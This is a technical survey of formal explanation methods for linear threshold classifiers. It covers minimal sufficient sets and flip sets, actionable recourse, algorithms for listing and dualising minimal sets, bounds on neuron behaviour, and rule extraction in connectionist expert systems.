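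Removing inputs suits text, because a page contains a small fraction of the vocabulary and adding arbitrary words would make little sense as an explanation. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost explain a document's label by a minimal set of words whose removal changes the label. For a linear classifier, they rank the words on the page by weight times value, because removing a word lowers the score by that product. They prove that removing words from the top of this list until the label changes gives an explanation of the smallest possible size.

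They tested the method on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, using a vocabulary of 73,730 words. The classifier was meant to keep advertisements off objectionable pages, and a company offering such a service must be able to explain why it blocked a page. The linear classifier labelled 96.2% of the test pages correctly. With explanations limited to 30 words, the method found an explanation for 84% of the decisions it tried, and the smallest explanation had 15.1 words on average. Finding the first explanation took about three seconds. For a nonlinear classifier, the smallest explanation had 11.1 words on average, but the search took almost three minutes.

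One page lost its "adult" label when six words, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult", were removed. "Welcome" is relevant because many adult sites open with a page that greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

A list of the classifier's heaviest words is a poor substitute for these explanations. Martens and Provost needed more than 2,000 of the heaviest words to build an explanation for half of the adult-labelled pages they examined.

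Some pages had no explanation within the limit because they contained too much evidence of adult content. Among pages that the classifier had wrongly labelled as adult, 90.3% had an explanation, with an average of 9.2 words, compared with 76.0% and 15.3 words for correctly labelled adult pages. We would expect this difference if the mistaken decisions were closer to the threshold, but the authors do not report the margins.

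Martens and Provost treat explanations of the negative label as a different task. A page may be "non-adult" simply because it has no adult words, in which case removing words would not change the label. The four-input unit has the same problem at (0,0,0,0), where it is silent and every input is already zero. Removal helps only if words with negative weights lower the score, as I1 does at C. This was the case for all 46 adult pages that the classifier had missed. One of them became "adult" when "watch" and "bikini" were removed.

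### Changes with costs

A short flip set is of little use to a person who has been refused a loan if it contains their age. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on. Some inputs cannot change, and others can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The paper uses "flipset" for a list of possible changes to show to the person. Each change on the list alters the inputs in one flip set, as the term is used here.

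The greedy method still works when some inputs cannot change. We delete those inputs from the sorted list and proceed as before. At C, if I1 cannot change, the method returns {3}. If I3 cannot change either, no flip set remains, and the unit stays silent whatever values the other inputs take. In general, a person has no recourse exactly when the inputs that cannot change form a sufficient set.

Taking the heaviest inputs first can fail when inputs cost different amounts to change. Suppose that at A it costs 4 to change I1, 3 to change I2, 4 to change I3 and 3 to change I4. This rule gives {1,4}, at a cost of 7, but {2,4} also turns the unit off and costs 6. Ranking the inputs by weight per unit of cost gives {1,4} again. This is the same knapsack problem that arose for sufficient sets with unequal costs, so no simple ranking always works.

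Ustun and colleagues therefore give the problem to an integer-programming solver, a program that searches for the best solution among discrete choices. If the present sum is s and input i changes by ai, the solver looks for the cheapest permitted changes that satisfy

w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an ≥ T − s.

The method either returns an optimal solution or proves that no solution exists. In the reported experiments, with 10 to 26 features, this took less than a tenth of a second, so the problem's worst-case difficulty had little effect.

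For numerical inputs, the size of each change matters as well as the choice of inputs. One applicant in the credit data could get credit by raising the most recent payment from $0 to $790. A payment of $515 was enough if the number of recent months with a zero balance also rose from one to two. The two inputs changed in the second option are not a minimal flip set, because changing the payment alone can flip the decision, but some applicants would find this option easier.

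The same authors measured how training choices affect recourse, using records of 30,000 credit-card customers. They trained classifiers under increasing pressure to use fewer features. Accuracy hardly changed, but some people lost all recourse. The median person who still had recourse had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles under the weakest pressure and by 39 under the strongest. The authors traced the loss of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. They suggest asking about recent defaults instead.

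### What has to stay the same

A flip set is defined with all other inputs held fixed. Ustun and colleagues warn that an applicant who makes the recommended changes may still be refused because another of their features has changed in the meantime. They suggest telling the applicant which other features must not change.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* gives a way to find those features. The method changes the inputs in the flip set, then searches for a minimal sufficient set at the new input that contains all the changed inputs. The paper proves that such a set always exists if the flip set is minimal. The sufficient set's other members, which the authors call the "support", have to stay as they are, and all inputs outside the sufficient set can vary freely.

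| Starting input | Change | Has to stay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | I2 on | I1 on | silent |
| B | I3 off | I1 on | silent |
| B | I4 off | I1 on | silent |
| C | I1 off | I4 on | fires |
| C | I3 on | I2 off, I4 on | fires |

I1 belongs to no minimal flip set at B, but all three flips there work only if it keeps its value. The flips at A don't need any other input to stay the same. All of A's inputs favour firing, so only the inputs we change can keep the unit silent afterwards. A's five minimal flip sets therefore match the five combinations of values that force the unit to be silent.

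The support can be much larger than the flip set. The same paper covers 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. For tree-based classifiers, the average flip set had 2.0 features and the average support had 8.2. For small neural networks, the averages were 2.1 and 20.6 features.

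## How can all the minimal sets be listed?

The greedy method finds one smallest set, but A = (0,0,1,1) has three minimal sufficient sets and five minimal flip sets. A reader who sees only {1,4} does not learn that the unit would also have fired with I1 on, because {2,3,4} is sufficient, or with I4 off, because {1,2,3} is sufficient. Testing every subset would find all the minimal sets, but 20 inputs have more than a million subsets and 60 have more than 10^18.

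Marques-Silva and colleagues list the minimal sufficient sets with a search that skips every branch that contains none. The search has polynomial delay, meaning the time between one set and the next grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs, however many sets there are.

### The search

For a firing unit, the target is the quota, T − L, which is 9 in the four-input unit. The search works as follows:

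1. Sort the supporting inputs from heaviest to lightest.
2. Go down the list, taking every input, until the total weight reaches the target. Report the inputs taken.
3. Go back to the last input taken and skip it instead. All inputs further down the list become available again.
4. If the available inputs could still bring the total up to the target, continue down the list as in step 2. Otherwise, repeat step 3.
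5. Stop when there is no taken input left to go back to.

At A, the sorted list is I4 (5), I1 (4), I3 (3), I2 (2):

| Taken | Skipped | Total | Still available | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I4, I1 | none | 9 | 5 | report {1,4} |
| I4 | I1 | 5 | 5 | continue |
| I4, I3, I2 | I1 | 10 | 0 | report {2,3,4} |
| I4, I3 | I1, I2 | 8 | 0 | go back |
| I4 | I1, I3 | 5 | 2 | go back |
| none | I4 | 0 | 9 | continue |
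| I1, I3, I2 | I4 | 9 | 0 | report {1,2,3} |
| I1, I3 | I4, I2 | 7 | 0 | go back |
| I1 | I4, I3 | 4 | 2 | go back |
| none | I4, I1 | 0 | 5 | stop |

The first set comes from the greedy method, so it is always a smallest set. The later sets may not come in order of size, so if we have to stop early, we may miss sets smaller than some we have listed.

Marques-Silva and colleagues use a strict inequality because their classifier gives the positive answer only when its sum is above zero, but the four-input unit also fires on a tie. If we required a total above 9 at A, the search would miss {1,4} and {1,2,3}, which weigh exactly 9, and would report {1,3,4} and {1,2,4} instead. With whole-number weights, we can keep the strict test and lower the target to 8.

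Implementations should also use the version of the step 4 test given in the paper's proof. The paper's pseudo-code counts the input just skipped as still available, so it can search a branch that contains no minimal sets.

### Why the list is correct

Every reported set is minimal. The search adds inputs from heaviest to lightest and stops as soon as their total weight reaches the target. The last input added is therefore the lightest in the set, and the total was too low without it. Removing any other input would lower the total by at least as much, so it would again fall short of the target.

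This step fails if we sort the list differently. With the lightest input first, the search at A would report five sets, including {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}, which are not minimal because {1,4} is already sufficient.

The search also finds every minimal set. For any minimal sufficient set M, one branch takes each member of M and skips every other input. Until the search takes the last member of M on this branch, the total stays below the target, since otherwise a smaller part of M would be sufficient, so the search doesn't stop too early. It doesn't backtrack too early either, because the remaining members of M are enough to reach the target. When it takes the last member, it reports M. It cannot report M twice, because every set has its own sequence of takes and skips and the search follows each sequence at most once.

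Finally, the search has no dead ends. It continues down a branch only if the inputs still available could bring the total up to the target, so taking them one after another must produce a set to report.

With n inputs, the search therefore goes back at most n steps after reporting a set, then forward at most n steps to the next set. Each step needs one addition or subtraction and one comparison, if we compute the total weight below each position in the list in advance. The delay between sets is linear in n, after an initial sort that takes on the order of n log n steps.

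Marques-Silva and colleagues note that 1980s methods for knapsack constraints already guaranteed a quadratic delay. A linear delay leaves little room for improvement, since a set can have up to n members and writing out that many takes linear time.

The search also works for inputs with more than two values if we replace each weight with how much of the gap that input closes. For the radio listener, it returns {1,2} and then stops.

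### Listing the flip sets

The test for a flip set also compares the total weight of some supporting inputs with a fixed number, so the same search lists the minimal flip sets if we change the target. At A, the margin is 5, so a flip set must have a total weight of more than 5.

The search takes I4 and I1, which weigh 9, and reports {1,4}. Skipping I1 and taking I3 gives {3,4}, with a weight of 8. Skipping I3 as well and taking I2 gives {2,4}, with a weight of 7. I4 alone weighs only 5, so the search goes back and skips I4. It then reports {1,3}, with a weight of 7, and {1,2}, with a weight of 6. If it skips I1 too, only I3 and I2 are left. They weigh exactly 5, which is not enough, so the search stops.

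The search works the same way for a silent unit, with the two tests for silent units.

### How long the list can be

The full list can be long even when each set is found quickly. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs of weight 1, all on, and a threshold of 10. Any 10 inputs are enough to keep the unit firing, but 9 are not, so the minimal sufficient sets are the 184,756 ways of choosing 10 inputs from 20. The margin is 10, so a minimal flip set has 11 inputs, and there are 167,960 such sets.

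A decision with 20 inputs has at most 184,756 minimal sets of either kind. No minimal set contains another, and Sperner's theorem (1928) limits the size of any such family to the number of ways of choosing half the elements, here 10 of 20.

A unit with 100 equal weights and a threshold of 50 would have about 10^29 minimal sufficient sets. A program that listed a million of them every 12 seconds would need about 4 × 10^16 years. In these examples, "any ten inputs" or "any fifty inputs" describes the whole list, but the list for a unit with unequal weights can rarely be described so simply.

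### The 2020 experiment

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the search on naive Bayes classifiers, which they treated as linear, for 37 datasets with up to 32 features each. The classifiers averaged 77.7% accuracy on the test cases. For each of 94,174 cases, the program listed minimal sufficient sets until it had found all of them or reached a million.

The program found 29,207.5 sets per case on average. Some cases had only one set, while others reached the limit, so the true average is higher. The program took 0.23 seconds per case on average and never more than 12 seconds, even to list a million sets.

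The researchers compared the direct search with the method of Shih and colleagues, which first compiles the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that represents the function it computes. The compiler accepted only yes/no features, so the researchers recoded the data and retrained the classifiers for this comparison. With limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, the compiler handled 9 of the 37 classifiers. It ran out of memory on 19 and out of time on the other 9. Successful compilations took between 1 and 4,300 seconds. Even excluding that time, listing the sets from the diagram took 4 to 20 times as long as the direct search. The results date from 2020, but the reason for the difference does not depend on the hardware. The search needs only the weights and one case, whereas the diagram has to represent the function for every possible input.

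A complete list can also be used to check other explanation methods. On two of the datasets, Marques-Silva and colleagues counted how often each feature appeared in the minimal sufficient sets. They compared the most common features with those chosen by Anchor and SHAP, two widely used methods that don't guarantee sufficiency. The choices usually overlapped, but in more than 2,000 cases Anchor's explanation contained none of the most common features. They consider such an explanation less trustworthy.

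This test is rough because the count doesn't reflect how much each feature contributes to the sum. At A, every input appears in two of the three minimal sufficient sets, although I4 has a weight of 5 and I2 a weight of only 2.

### From one list to the other

Sometimes we have one of the lists but not the weights. For example, a committee's rules might name the minimal groups that can pass a motion, and we might want to find the minimal groups that can block one. These blocking groups are the minimal hitting sets of the passing groups, just as minimal flip sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets. Finding one list from the other is called dualisation.

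There can be far more minimal flip sets than minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a function has 20 pairs of inputs and outputs 1 if both inputs in at least one pair are on. This is a larger version of the rule "X1 and X2, or X3 and X4", which no threshold unit can compute. When every input is on, there are 20 minimal sufficient sets, one for each pair. To flip the decision, we have to switch off an input in every pair. Each minimal flip set therefore contains one input from each pair, which gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, sets.

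Such growth cannot occur with threshold functions. In 1985, Peled and Simeone proved that a threshold function with n inputs and m minimal sufficient sets has at most nm + m + n minimal flip sets. (Here and below, every input has the value that favours firing, as at A.) Their algorithm finds the flip sets in time on the order of n³m. Crama's *Dualization of Regular Boolean Functions* gives a simpler method that takes time on the order of n²m.

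Crama's method uses the order of the inputs from heaviest to lightest, but not the weights themselves. If a minimal sufficient set contains the lightest input, removing that input leaves a set that is no longer sufficient. Adding any other missing input makes the set sufficient again, because that input is at least as heavy as the one removed. All the inputs outside the remaining set therefore form a minimal flip set.

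This produces every minimal flip set that contains the lightest input. Adding the lightest input to the inputs outside such a flip set gives a sufficient set, because the flip set is minimal. Removing any member of this sufficient set leaves at most the weight of the inputs outside the flip set, which is not enough. The sufficient set is therefore minimal and contains the lightest input, so the method has already used it.

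The other flip sets leave the lightest input alone. To find them, we hold it at its present value, delete it from the sufficient sets, discard any set that is no longer minimal, and repeat the procedure with the inputs that are left. At A, this gives:

| Inputs held | Minimal sufficient sets of the rest | Lightest input left | Flip sets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | {1,4}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} | I2 | {2,4}, {1,2} |
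| I2 | {1,4}, {1,3}, {3,4} | I3 | {3,4}, {1,3} |
| I2, I3 | {1}, {4} | I1 | {1,4} |

Once we also hold I1, the decision is fixed and the procedure ends with all five flip sets.

Crama shows that each member of each sufficient set leads to at most one flip set. The three sufficient sets at A have 2, 3 and 3 members, so A could have at most eight flip sets. The 20 pairs have 40 members, so a threshold function with those sufficient sets could have at most 40 minimal flip sets, far fewer than 1,048,576. The argument also works with the lists swapped, so for a threshold function neither list can be more than n times as long as the other.

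Peled and Simeone's result also settled how to tell whether a given list of minimal sufficient sets comes from a threshold function, a problem that had been open for years. Once we have the lists of minimal sufficient sets and minimal flip sets, we need weights and a quota such that the total weight of each minimal sufficient set reaches the quota and the total weight of the inputs outside each minimal flip set falls short of it. Linear programming can find such weights and a quota, or show that none exist, in polynomial time.

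### Monotone functions in general

Many monotone functions have no order of inputs that makes Crama's method work. For these, the best known general method is an algorithm Fredman and Khachiyan published in 1996. It checks whether a proposed second list is complete and, if not, finds a missing set, so repeated calls produce the whole list. If N is the combined length of the two lists, each check takes time N raised to a power on the order of log N / log log N. This running time is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows very slowly with N, whereas a polynomial's exponent is constant.

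Mezzini, Cuartero Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental algorithms for the dualization problem*, state that dualisation has been shown to be solvable in polynomial time. That result has not gained acceptance. More than a year later, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026), in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, still describe the question as open and the 1996 algorithm as the fastest known.

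Their own result, whose proof OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found, suggests instead that no polynomial method for dualisation exists. It relies on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three terms can be true. They convert a formula with n variables into two lists, the second of which is incomplete exactly when the formula can be true. The combined length of the lists is 2 raised to a power on the order of n^(2/3) · (log n)^(1/3). A polynomial method for dualisation would therefore solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, which the exponential time hypothesis rules out.

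Two weeks later, that hypothesis turned out to be false. Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI's new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2 raised to a power on the order of n · log log n / √(log n), times a polynomial factor. The argument for the dualisation lower bound assumed the hypothesis, so it no longer works. The bound itself may still be true, as Fortnow points out about such results in general.

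The construction does not depend on the hypothesis. A polynomial method for dualisation would still give an algorithm for 3-SAT, and for large n its exponent would be far smaller than the new algorithm's, so finding such a method would also be a second major advance on 3-SAT.

*Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (Elbassioni, 2026) proves a narrower result without any such assumption. Each of Fredman and Khachiyan's two algorithms needs more than polynomially many recursive calls on some pairs of lists. For the faster one, the number of calls can reach N raised to a power on the order of √(log N / log log N). A different algorithm could still be polynomial. In practice, both algorithms run much faster than their proven upper limits.

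## How much of a unit's behaviour does a partial list cover?

A complete list of minimal sets can be so long that the search has to stop early, but the entries already found are still correct. Borowski and Choi use two partial lists, one of prime implicants for firing and one for not firing, to bound the whole unit's behaviour from both sides.

### Inner and outer bounds

Suppose we have found that the four-input unit always fires when I1 is off and I4 is on, and never fires when I1 is on and I4 is off. Each of these combinations covers four of the sixteen input patterns. The other eight patterns are unsettled, so the unit fires on at least four patterns and at most twelve.

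The patterns that match a listed firing combination form an inner bound, because the unit fires on all of them and perhaps on others. The patterns that match no listed silence combination form an outer bound, which contains every pattern on which the unit fires and perhaps some on which it does not. Longer lists enlarge the inner bound and shrink the outer one. When both lists are complete, the two bounds are the same set, which in this case contains six patterns.

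We don't need the bounds for a single pattern, since we can add up its weights. They help with questions about many patterns at once, such as how often the unit fires, or whether it ever fires when two particular inputs are on. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes a similar use of bounds in machine learning. The method works through part of a logical formula and builds two circuits, one from the satisfying assignments found so far and one from the non-satisfying ones. The formula's true probability lies between the values they give.

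### Counting each pattern once

An implicant that fixes k of n inputs leaves n − k free, so it determines the unit's output for 2^(n−k) patterns, or 1/2^k of the total. An implicant that fixes two inputs covers a quarter of the patterns whether the unit has four inputs or 784, and each further fixed input halves that share. Short implicants are worth finding first because they cover the most patterns.

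We can't add the shares, because a pattern can match more than one prime implicant. The three prime implicants for firing cover 4, 2 and 2 patterns, a total of 8, but the unit fires on only 6. The sum counts A = (0,0,1,1) three times because it matches all three. The overlap is greater for silence, where five prime implicants cover four patterns each, a total of 20, but only 10 patterns are silent.

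Borowski and Choi avoid this by counting the branches of a decision tree. Any two branches require different values for at least one input, so no pattern belongs to both, and their sizes can be added.

### Best-first search

Fixing an input turns a threshold test into one with one fewer input. For example, with I4 on, the test becomes −4·I1 − 2·I2 + 3·I3 ≥ −2. These tests are the nodes of the tree, and its leaves are tests whose outcome no longer depends on any input.

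The search for the inner bound keeps a queue of unfinished tests. It repeatedly takes the test that can reach an always-firing leaf with the fewest inputs fixed and splits it on the heaviest free input, into one test with that input on and one with it off. Ranking a test is quick because the greedy method for smallest sufficient sets gives the number of inputs still needed.

The table below shows the search on the four-input unit. The third column gives the number of inputs already fixed plus the number still needed. When tests tie, the search picks the one that still needs fewer inputs.

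| Inputs fixed | Remaining test | Fixed + needed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4·I1 − 2·I2 + 3·I3 + 5·I4 ≥ 3 | 0 + 2 | split on I4 |
| I4 on | −4·I1 − 2·I2 + 3·I3 ≥ −2 | 1 + 1 | split on I1 |
| I4 on, I1 off | −2·I2 + 3·I3 ≥ −2 | 2 + 0 | always fires, 4 patterns |
| I4 on, I1 on | −2·I2 + 3·I3 ≥ 2 | 2 + 2 | split on I3 |
| I4 on, I1 on, I3 on | −2·I2 ≥ −1 | 3 + 1 | split on I2 |
| I4 on, I1 on, I3 on, I2 off | 0 ≥ −1 | 4 + 0 | always fires, 1 pattern |
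| I4 off | −4·I1 − 2·I2 + 3·I3 ≥ 3 | 1 + 3 | split on I1 |
| I4 off, I1 off | −2·I2 + 3·I3 ≥ 3 | 2 + 2 | split on I3 |
| I4 off, I1 off, I3 on | −2·I2 ≥ 0 | 3 + 1 | split on I2 |
| I4 off, I1 off, I3 on, I2 off | 0 ≥ 0 | 4 + 0 | always fires, 1 pattern |

The three leaves contain 4, 1 and 1 patterns, for the correct total of six. To turn a leaf into a prime implicant, we drop the values that are unfavourable to firing. The second leaf loses "I1 on" and becomes (I2 off, I3 on, I4 on), and the third loses "I4 off" and becomes (I1 off, I2 off, I3 on).

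The splits also produce five tests that can never fire. A separate search for the outer bound collects them, again starting with those that fix the fewest inputs. They contain 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 patterns.

The depth of a leaf is the number of a pattern's inputs we have to read, from heaviest to lightest, before the output is certain. Two inputs are enough for half of this unit's patterns.

Borowski and Choi describe the ranking as the number of inputs still to be fixed. They intend the leaves to come out in order of depth, which requires adding the number of inputs already fixed, as the A* search they mention does. In a majority vote among five equal inputs, ranking by the remaining inputs alone would report a leaf with five inputs fixed before two of the leaves with four fixed.

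The paper also prints the rule for tests that always fail as U ≤ T, when it should be U < T. The test −2·I2 + 3·I3 ≥ 3 in the table has U = T = 3. A program that followed the printed rule would discard it, miss the pattern (0,0,1,0), and count five firing patterns instead of six. The paper's tree correctly continues past this test.

### A cover and the complete list

A set of implicants covers a function if every input on which the function outputs 1 matches at least one of them. For some functions, a cover can leave out prime implicants. The rule "if a then b, otherwise c" has three prime implicants: (a, b), (not a, c) and (b, c). The first two cover the function, because any input that matches (b, c) also matches one of them.

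No prime implicant can be left out of a threshold unit's cover. If every input outside a given prime implicant takes the value least favourable to firing, the unit still fires, but no other prime implicant matches this pattern, so the cover must include the given one. *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) states the general result that the unique minimal cover of a unate function consists of all its prime implicants. This result goes back to Quine in 1954.

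Covering all of a threshold unit's firing patterns requires its complete list of prime implicants, so any shorter list leaves some patterns uncovered.

Best-first search does not always give the most coverage possible for a list of a given length. Taking the shallowest leaves first gives the most coverage for a given number of leaves from one tree, but prime implicants from different trees can overlap less and so cover more. On the silent side of the four-input unit, the first two leaves settle six patterns, while the pair (I1 on, I2 on) and (I3 off, I4 off) settles seven.

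### Digits and votes

Borowski and Choi trained 45 units, one to distinguish each pair of handwritten digits, and another unit on the 1984 congressional voting records. They compared best-first search with the greedy depth-first search of Marques-Silva and colleagues and with a naive depth-first search that takes the inputs in their original order.

| | Digits 0 and 1 | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 784 | 16 |
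| Complete list for firing | 220,640 | 1,243 |
| Complete list for silence | 229,964 | 1,193 |
| 95% coverage, best-first | 65,176 | 406 |
| 95% coverage, greedy depth-first | 176,219 | 893 |
| 95% coverage, naive depth-first | 873,228 | 3,384 |

Coverage of 95% means the gap between the two bounds is 5% of all possible patterns. The paper plots both bounds against a single axis, so these counts seem to apply to each of the two lists, which would roughly double the total work.

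Greedy depth-first search needs more implicants than best-first search because it has to finish a branch before it can move to a better one. Naive depth-first search also builds a worse tree, because it splits on light inputs before heavy ones. This cuts the digit unit's firing patterns into 839,075 pieces instead of 220,640. Across all 45 pairs of digits, greedy depth-first search needed on average 2.74 times as many implicants as best-first search, and naive search needed 51 times as many. For the digits 2 and 8, the factors were 8 and 419.

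Best-first search reached 95% coverage with about 29% of the complete list for the digits and a third of it for the votes. This saves a program considerable work, but 65,176 implicants are too many for a person to read, and even the 406 for the voting unit are a much longer description than its 16 weights and threshold.

The start of the list is easier to read. Three of the shortest explanations for "Democrat" share two votes: a yes on a budget resolution that raised taxes and cut military spending, and a no on freezing physicians' fees. Each adds one more vote, which is a no on restricting the hiring of unauthorised workers, a yes on cutting funds for synthetic fuels, or a no on a tax deduction for education. Each explanation settles the unit's decision for 8,192 of the 65,536 possible voting records. Because they overlap, the three together settle 14,336. Three of the shortest explanations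 for "Republican" have five votes each and together settle another 4,096, so these six explanations cover 28% of all records.

The unit labelled 97.70% of its training examples correctly, but this figure may be inflated. The authors filled in each missing vote with the majority vote of the member's own party, so on bills that divided the parties, the filled-in vote revealed the party the unit was supposed to predict.

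### Six pixels that make a "4"

For one image that the 4-against-8 unit labelled a 4, Borowski and Choi show a sufficient set of six pixels: three white ones at the left and right of the image and three black ones near the top. For an 8, two black pixels at the sides and one white pixel near the top were enough. They infer that the unit detects the horizontal stroke of a 4 at the sides and the closed loop of an 8 at the top.

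This simple pattern gave the unit a training accuracy of 92.88%. As we would expect, the unit mislabelled some digits that did not fit the pattern, and the paper shows a 4 and an 8 as examples. We could not have learned from accuracy alone how little of the image the unit needs. Since the six pixels are sufficient, the unit also labels an image that is black except for the three white dots as a "4", and does the same for one in every 64 images of random noise.

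*On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations* (Kennedy, Kindo and Choi, 2023) reports a similar result for a unit that distinguishes 4s from 9s. The black pixels in its explanation of a 4 are mostly at the top, where a 9 would close. The paper concludes that the unit had learned patterns in the training set but not what a digit is.

### Limits of the coverage result

The digit units were favourable cases because Borowski and Choi trained them with a strong L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and so removes many pixels from the search. The search for the 0-against-1 unit covered far fewer than 784 pixels. It must have covered at least 21, because the unit's lists are longer than Sperner's theorem allows for 20 inputs.

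The method would be impractical for a unit with many equal weights. Suppose all 784 pixels had weight 1 and the threshold were 392. Every prime implicant for firing would fix 392 pixels, so settling even a quarter of all patterns would take at least 2^390 of them, or about 10^117. Giving up the guarantee of correctness would reduce the size of the list, but not enough to make the method practical. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (2009) shows that a two-level formula approximating a majority vote among n inputs needs a size exponential in √n, even if it may be wrong in either direction on a fixed share of patterns.

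A best-first search can also run out of memory, because it must keep every unfinished test in its queue, while a depth-first search stores only its current branch. For the unit with 20 equal weights and a threshold of 10, the queue would at one point hold 92,378 tests. Borowski and Choi acknowledge that the queue can grow exponentially.

The most serious limit is that coverage counts every pixel pattern equally, and almost all of the 2^784 patterns look like random noise. A gap of 5% leaves about 5 × 10^234 patterns unsettled, which could include every digit anyone has ever written. Coverage therefore does not measure how many real digits match an entry on the list.

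In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain image classifiers by minimal sets of concepts, such as "harbour" for a picture of a ship. They compute these sets for each image in a collection and count how often each occurs. A few short sets were enough to explain the output for a large majority of the images, and they also applied to new images on which the model behaved the same way. These results are evidence about images like those in the collection, whereas an inner bound holds for every pattern it contains.

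Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, go further towards short rules. Their model classifies documents in a network by a weighted sum of the words in each document and its neighbours. They find a minimal sufficient set for every document, then train decision trees on these sets and read general rules off the branches. Compared with an earlier rule-extraction method, theirs used up to 83.8% fewer rules and improved agreement with the model by up to 30.2%. The minimal sets are guaranteed to be sufficient, but the rules are not guaranteed to match the model, so their agreement has to be measured. Applying a rule to a new document also requires running the model and finding the document's minimal set first, because the rules refer to the words in that set.

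### From one unit to several

Choi's group has continued to work on bounds. Borowski and Choi followed the conference paper with a journal article, *On Bounding the Behavior of Neurons* (2024). Boyce's *Towards Bounding the Behavior of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an improved way to bound single neurons. Boyce and Choi's *Anytime Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDS* (2025) covers building decision diagrams step by step.

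*Advances in Bounding the Behavior of Neural Networks*, a short report from the same group, describes combining the bounds on several units by passing them through a network of logical gates. If two units feed an AND gate, the gate is certain to output 1 on patterns inside both inner bounds and 0 on patterns outside either outer bound. If each unit leaves 5% of patterns unsettled, the gate can leave up to 10% unsettled.

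*Towards Bounding the Behaviour of Neural Networks* (2026), a student project supervised by Choi, tries the incremental approach on an image-recognition network with 67 neurons. It lists typical images that activate each neuron and merges them into a picture of what the network responds to. The preliminary results show interpretable patterns, but a merged picture no longer guarantees anything about the network's output.

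## Can interchangeable inputs be grouped into one short rule?

The unit with 20 equal weights has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, but "any ten of the twenty inputs" describes them all. When inputs are interchangeable, a rule can specify how many are needed instead of listing which ones. Researchers developed such rules in the 1980s and early 1990s while trying to combine neural networks with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's if-then rules.

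### Rules produced on request

Getting rules from a specialist was the slowest and most expensive part of building an expert system. Stephen Gallant's MACIE (Matrix Controlled Inference Engine, 1985) instead used a table of weights learned from examples. Each row is a threshold unit whose inputs are +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown.

MACIE could often reach a conclusion before all the inputs were known. Gallant's patent, *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, gives the test. Let K be the weighted sum of the known inputs plus a constant, and let U be the total absolute weight of the unknown inputs. If |K| is greater than U, the unknown inputs cannot change the sign of the sum, so the decision is final and the known inputs are a sufficient set.

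With inputs of +1 and −1, written t1 to t4, the four-input unit becomes

−4·t1 − 2·t2 + 3·t3 + 5·t4 − 3 > 0.

When a decision is still open, MACIE requests the unknown input with the largest absolute weight. At A = (0,0,1,1), it would request I4 and then I1. With I4 on and I1 off, K would be 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 and U would be 5, so the unit fires whatever the values of I2 and I3. At C = (1,0,0,1), it would need I4, I1 and I3, which give K = −5 and U = 2. These three inputs are sufficient to show that the unit stays silent, but they are not minimal, because I4 is on and pushes the unit toward firing.

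In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, Gallant (1987) remarks that MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules even though its knowledge base contained none. The weights make this possible because any set of known values that is enough to determine a decision can serve as the "if" part of a rule.

*An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability* (Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas, 2001) describes how a later system shortens such rules. The system leaves out unknown and opposing conditions, then drops the lightest supporting conditions that are not needed. One of its units diagnoses a made-up disease, supercilliosis, with a constant of −0.4 and weights of 3.6 for hair loss, 3.6 for swollen feet and −0.8 for red ears. A patient has only hair loss, so the sum is 0.4 and the diagnosis is positive. The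 explanation is "if hair loss and no red ears, then supercilliosis". Those two conditions and the constant add up to 4.0, and swollen feet could take away only 3.6. Hair loss alone would not be enough, so the two conditions form a minimal sufficient set.

### Choosing among several conclusions

Some of MACIE's conclusions are mutually exclusive, and among those only the one with the highest sum counts as true. Gallant's 1987 example has three goals and three inputs. V2 is true, while V1 and V3 are unknown.

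| Goal | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7. The unknown inputs can change this lead by at most |2 − 3| + |−5 − (−4)| = 2, so G2 is false. G3 leads G1 by only 3, and the unknown inputs can change that lead by up to 10, of which V3 accounts for 9. MACIE therefore requests V3 and, without needing V1, concludes G1 if V3 is true and G3 if V3 is false.

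Subtracting one row from another turns each comparison into a threshold unit, which lets us find the shortest justification for each conclusion. G1 minus G3 has a constant of −2 and weights −1, −1 and 9. G1 minus G2 has a constant of 1 and weights 0, 3 and 10. If V3 is true, both differences are positive whatever V1 and V2 are, so the rule is "if V3, then G1". The rule for G3 needs two conditions, "if V2 and not V3", because G2 has the highest sum when all three inputs are false.

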